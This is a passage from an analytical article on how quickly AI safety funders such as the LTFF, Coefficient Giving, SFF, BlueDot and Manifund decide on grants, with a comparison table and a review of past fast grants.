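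Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and fund managers typically worked three to ten hours a week on grants. Bergal had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. This brought in good grants that other funders never saw, Bergal thought, but it gave part-time managers many separate deadlines to track instead of one busy stretch per round. As managers left, more and more decisions waited on Bergal.

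AISTOF has no fixed rounds either, and all of its decisions depend on one person. Its workload is much lighter, since it makes about 50 grants a year, compared with the LTFF's 263 in the year to March 2023. It also has no open application form, so nobody has to reject hundreds of requests. But AISTOF is growing, and growth caused the LTFF's trouble.

It is hard to say whether Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was any slower at the time. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, someone from the fund guessed that it would leave most LTFF grantees waiting for many months, or quickly tell them to apply elsewhere. A colleague replied that the commenter's figures for Open Philanthropy were probably far off.

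### Coefficient Giving speeds up

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* page, online in April 2026, lists one to three months for a typical investigation and four to six for a complex or multi-year one. Approval usually takes another week or two. Payment then took a median of 22 days in 2024 for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits and 76 for foreign universities. So an American charity would typically wait about two to four months from the start of an investigation to payment. It could start planning earlier, since more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through.

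In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking described a faster process. Staff had shortened their investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its primary investigator. In the post's example, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

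That is a single example that Coefficient chose, and it was probably among the year's quickest decisions. A Fields medallist's ability in mathematics also takes little checking. Coefficient hasn't published a median decision time for 2026. Still, the grant was about 100 times the size of AISTOF's average grant through Manifund, so it is strong evidence that a large funder can decide within two weeks when it wants to.

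The post gives two reasons to hurry. Many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would drastically change society, sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years, and Coefficient expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they get today is worth more than money they get in two years, and groups that grow now will be able to use the new donors' money well. This argument for speed differs from the one for tactical grants. It favours giving large sums this year rather than next, and a two-month investigation would do little harm.

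Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting groups) in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Yet Coefficient wrote in a post that staff time is "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact", which is close to what Zhang said about the same funder in 2022. It also announced aggressive hiring, but according to Manifund, its careers page listed no open roles by mid-October.

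Short-staffed grantmakers have a good reason to look at the biggest proposals first. If a $50,000 request takes a tenth as many hours to review as a $10 million one, reviewing the larger request moves 20 times as much money per hour. So Coefficient can be very fast for Tsimerman and still be slow for a researcher who needs a modest sum within days.

Its open calls, where a stranger is most likely to apply, haven't obviously sped up. Manifund lists two, both of which promise decisions within three months. In an older call for similar work, Rose and Bergal expected to decide on most applications within eight weeks. These timelines are compatible, since the first covers all applications and the second only most, but neither is much use to someone who can wait only a month. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two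 weeks, but a yes was only an invitation to write a full proposal.

### Faster routes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants, which Zhang helps to allocate, are the oldest of the fast routes still running. A Speculator can in principle approve a grant one week after the request, but the fund sets no time limit, and a decision can come two weeks after the next round's deadline or later. Applicants must fill in the full form for the main round.

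The fund later evaluates Speculators' grants, including Zhang's, and adjusts their budgets based on the results. In the fund's example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The next round's evaluators judge the grant to be as valuable as $33,000 of that round's best-spent money. Jaan Tallinn has decided to add three times the judged value to Speculators' budgets, so this Speculator gets $99,000 back and ends up with $249,000. At that rate, a budget grows whenever a $50,000 grant is judged to be worth more than about $17,000, which is generous to Speculators who act quickly and are only roughly right.

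According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. The grant guarantees an application a place in the round, so the figure leaves out most of the people who asked for one and didn't get it, and it shouldn't be read as an approval rate. The guarantee also means that many Speculation Grants serve to get applications into the round rather than to meet an urgent need.

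BlueDot Impact reported that its Rapid Grants program began with 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in all, or about $650 each, mostly for computing costs on its course participants' research projects. It then raised the limit to $10,000 and aimed to decide in about five working days. By November 2026, the limit was $20,000 and the program had made 1,181 grants worth $3.5 million, according to Manifund. BlueDot Impact gives an average decision time of five days, so the program seems to have stayed quick while the number of grants grew about fifteenfold. An average can hide a few long waits, as it did for LTFF applicants. People already connected to BlueDot are also more likely to get a grant.

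Manifund's regrantors can also be quick. Manifund (2025) said it could get money to a grantee within days of a regrantor's recommendation, not counting the time the regrantor took to decide. It suggested using this fast funding for computing, travel or hiring someone exceptional, and leaving organisations' yearly budgets to slower funders with more money. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, now leads the Falcon Fund, which promises decisions in about a week.

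Other funders are slower. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the successor to the LTFF, describes its funding as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". It gives a response time of six to eight weeks and currently warns of longer waits on its application form. Funders evidently use "fast" for a wide range of response times, which is a reason not to read much into AISTOF's use of the word.

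Scheduled programs can also change or end between one deadline and the next. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, used to aim to decide on AI grants within eight weeks of a deadline. It has since replaced that program with a call that closed on October 31, 2026, and expects to take about three months to decide. Schmidt Sciences, whose AI safety program Zhang advises, closed two calls in May, with decisions due in the summer. It had announced no winners by November 1, though it may have told them privately.

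### Promises and results side by side

Most of the late 2026 figures in this table come from Manifund's bulletin. A blank cell means that no figure is available.

| Funder | Route | Stated time | Observed time | Typical grant | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Rolling applications | 8 weeks | 29 days (median) | about $35,000 | 2022–23 |
| Coefficient Giving | Standard investigation | 1–3 months, plus 1–2 weeks for approval | | | April 2026 |
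| Coefficient Giving | Complex or multi-year grant | 4–6 months, plus approval | | | April 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Tsimerman's institute | | 12 days (one grant) | $10 million | September 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Open calls | within 3 months | | | November 2026 |
| SFF | Speculation Grants | no limit; 1 week possible | | | February 2025 |
| SFF | Main round | | 161 days from deadline to results | about $550,000 | September 2026 |
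| Lightcone Commons | First round | about 2 months from deadline | | | November 2026 |
| BlueDot | Rapid Grants | about 5 working days | 5 days (average) | about $3,000 | November 2026 |
| BlueDot | Career Transition Grants | | 12 days (average) | about $59,000 | November 2026 |
| BlueDot | Seed Grants | about 4 weeks | | $20,000–$200,000 | November 2026 |
| Manifund | Falcon Fund | about 1 week | | $25,000–$150,000 | November 2026 |
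| GTR AI Safety Fund | Rolling applications | 21 days to a decision or a call | | | November 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Rolling applications | 6–8 weeks | | $10,000–$150,000 | November 2026 |
| Foresight | Current call | about 3 months from deadline | | $30,000–$100,000 | November 2026 |
| AISTOF | No open application | | | about $100,000 (through Manifund) | November 2026 |

These times are measured from different starting points, so small differences between rows mean little. The 12 days for Tsimerman's institute are counted from a first conversation. SFF's 161 days are counted from the application deadline, so someone who applied a month early waited a month longer.

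AISTOF is the only funder in the table with neither a stated nor an observed time, so the evidence for its speed here is Manifund's 2026 recommendation. Austin Chen and his colleagues at Manifund have handled enough of AISTOF's grants to know if Zhang usually dithered, but they mostly see the end of the process, after he has chosen a project and wants to send the money. They may not know how long he considered it, or who asked him for money and never got an answer. The recommendation is therefore decent evidence that Zhang is quick once he has decided to act, but only weak evidence about what happens before then.

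### Which quick grants worked

Unusually, Manifund has looked back at its fast grants and published some it had doubts about. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) describes three grants that were good fits for regranting and three that were poor fits. Richardson had only recently joined Manifund and called the review "low-confidence".

The best known good fit is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave its founders $143,200 in 2023, when they had no other research funding. Co-founder Jesse Hoogland said this let them start months earlier and probably helped them win later grants. Richardson thought they would probably have found the later money anyway, so the gain was mainly those months. The second was ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that had been running on $35,000 a year. Two regrantors gave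 it $37,000, and its subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000. The third was an overview of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly gave it $9,000, which covered the basic version. It got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition, and one of the two regrantors was less keen on it than Richardson.

The poor fits were larger on average. Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, got $200,000 for a test of AI abilities whose details were confidential. Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more capable models. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. He disputed its inclusion, partly because the publication was only two weeks old. SaferAI, a French group working on AI risk management, got $100,000, though its managers may have been too inexperienced to expand so quickly.

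Chen, who edited the review, noticed that the poor fits tended to be grants of $100,000 or more from one extremely busy regrantor to an established group that already had money. He stressed that these grants weren't necessarily bad, but that other funders could have made them too. AISTOF looks similar because one busy person makes its decisions, its grants through Manifund average about $100,000, and at least two of its known grantees, CFG and Neuronpedia, had other funders. But Zhang spends far more time on grants than a typical regrantor, so the comparison is imperfect.

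A year later, *Regranting in 2026* made a much bolder claim about Timaeus, which by then had merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund valued the 2023 grants as if they were shares in a start-up, and arrived at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all of its regranting. This was a fundraising post, and Manifund was crediting the first grants with money that Timaeus's later funders chose to give. If the founders would have found money a few months later anyway, Manifund can't take credit for most of that value.

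A more convincing case for small, quick grants is the $7,200 that Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave Rob Long in October 2023. It let Long spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A large funder was unlikely to investigate a grant that small. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems.

### What is left for a small, fast fund

Small grants to individuals used to be the obvious gap, and BlueDot has now filled much of it. The $3,000 visa fee and $13,000 stipend that Zhang paid for would both fit under the limit for BlueDot's Rapid Grants, but that program hadn't started when he made those grants. If it had, BlueDot might still have refused them, but S and J could have applied without knowing anyone who knew Zhang. In September 2026, Coefficient also handed BlueDot its program for people moving into the field, which suggests that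 Coefficient would rather pay someone else to make small grants than speed up its own.

Fast funding is scarcer above $200,000, where BlueDot's grants stop. Coefficient may move fast if a proposal interests it, and a few Speculators could spend most of their budgets on one grant. A group that needs $300,000 within a month and can't interest Coefficient has few other places to go. If AISTOF's grants outside Manifund average around $244,000, it may be filling this gap.

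That gap could shrink too. Oliver Habryka hopes Lightcone Commons will run monthly rounds in early 2027 and make decisions in two to three weeks on average. Its first round was on course to distribute about $45 million, slightly more than AISTOF expects to give in all of 2026.

Some projects need a different funder rather than a faster one. Adam Gleave, who recommended the SaferAI grant, noted that SaferAI can't take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest source. BlueDot might not be much of an alternative for such a group, since Coefficient gave it $25.6 million in 2025. Other work is legally awkward, and *Closing the LTFF* describes how one of the fund's managers gradually narrowed what he would consider to suit the charity that hosted it. A pooled fund with its own donors could take on some of these projects, although AISTOF's known grants, many of them tied to the British government,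 don't look like ones a large funder would avoid.

*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* also describes looking for people who didn't realise they should ask for money. These people won't fill in an application form, however quickly a funder would read it, but a well-connected grantmaker can sometimes find them. Finding them might be a better argument for AISTOF than its speed.

### What multi-year funding does

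In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab known for its work on AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to). That is about $35 million a year, nearly as much as AISTOF expects to give in total in 2026. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years.

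The length of these grants matters as well as their size. Redwood can offer a researcher a job that will still exist in 18 months, which a lab funded by six-month grants can't honestly do. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programs on the economics of AI. Its data on AI progress are useful largely because it keeps them up to date. A string of quick grants could add up to the same amount, but managers would never know whether the next one was coming and would spend much of their time asking for it. Under Coefficient's published process, a typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time.

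A three-year commitment is also costly to get wrong, so the four to six months that Coefficient has usually spent on complex or multi-year grants seems reasonable. Epoch already had funding and could plan its renewal well ahead, so it would have gained little from a decision in a week. Timaeus in 2023, by contrast, had a six-month plan and no research funding, and $143,200 was enough to find out whether its idea was worth a bigger grant.
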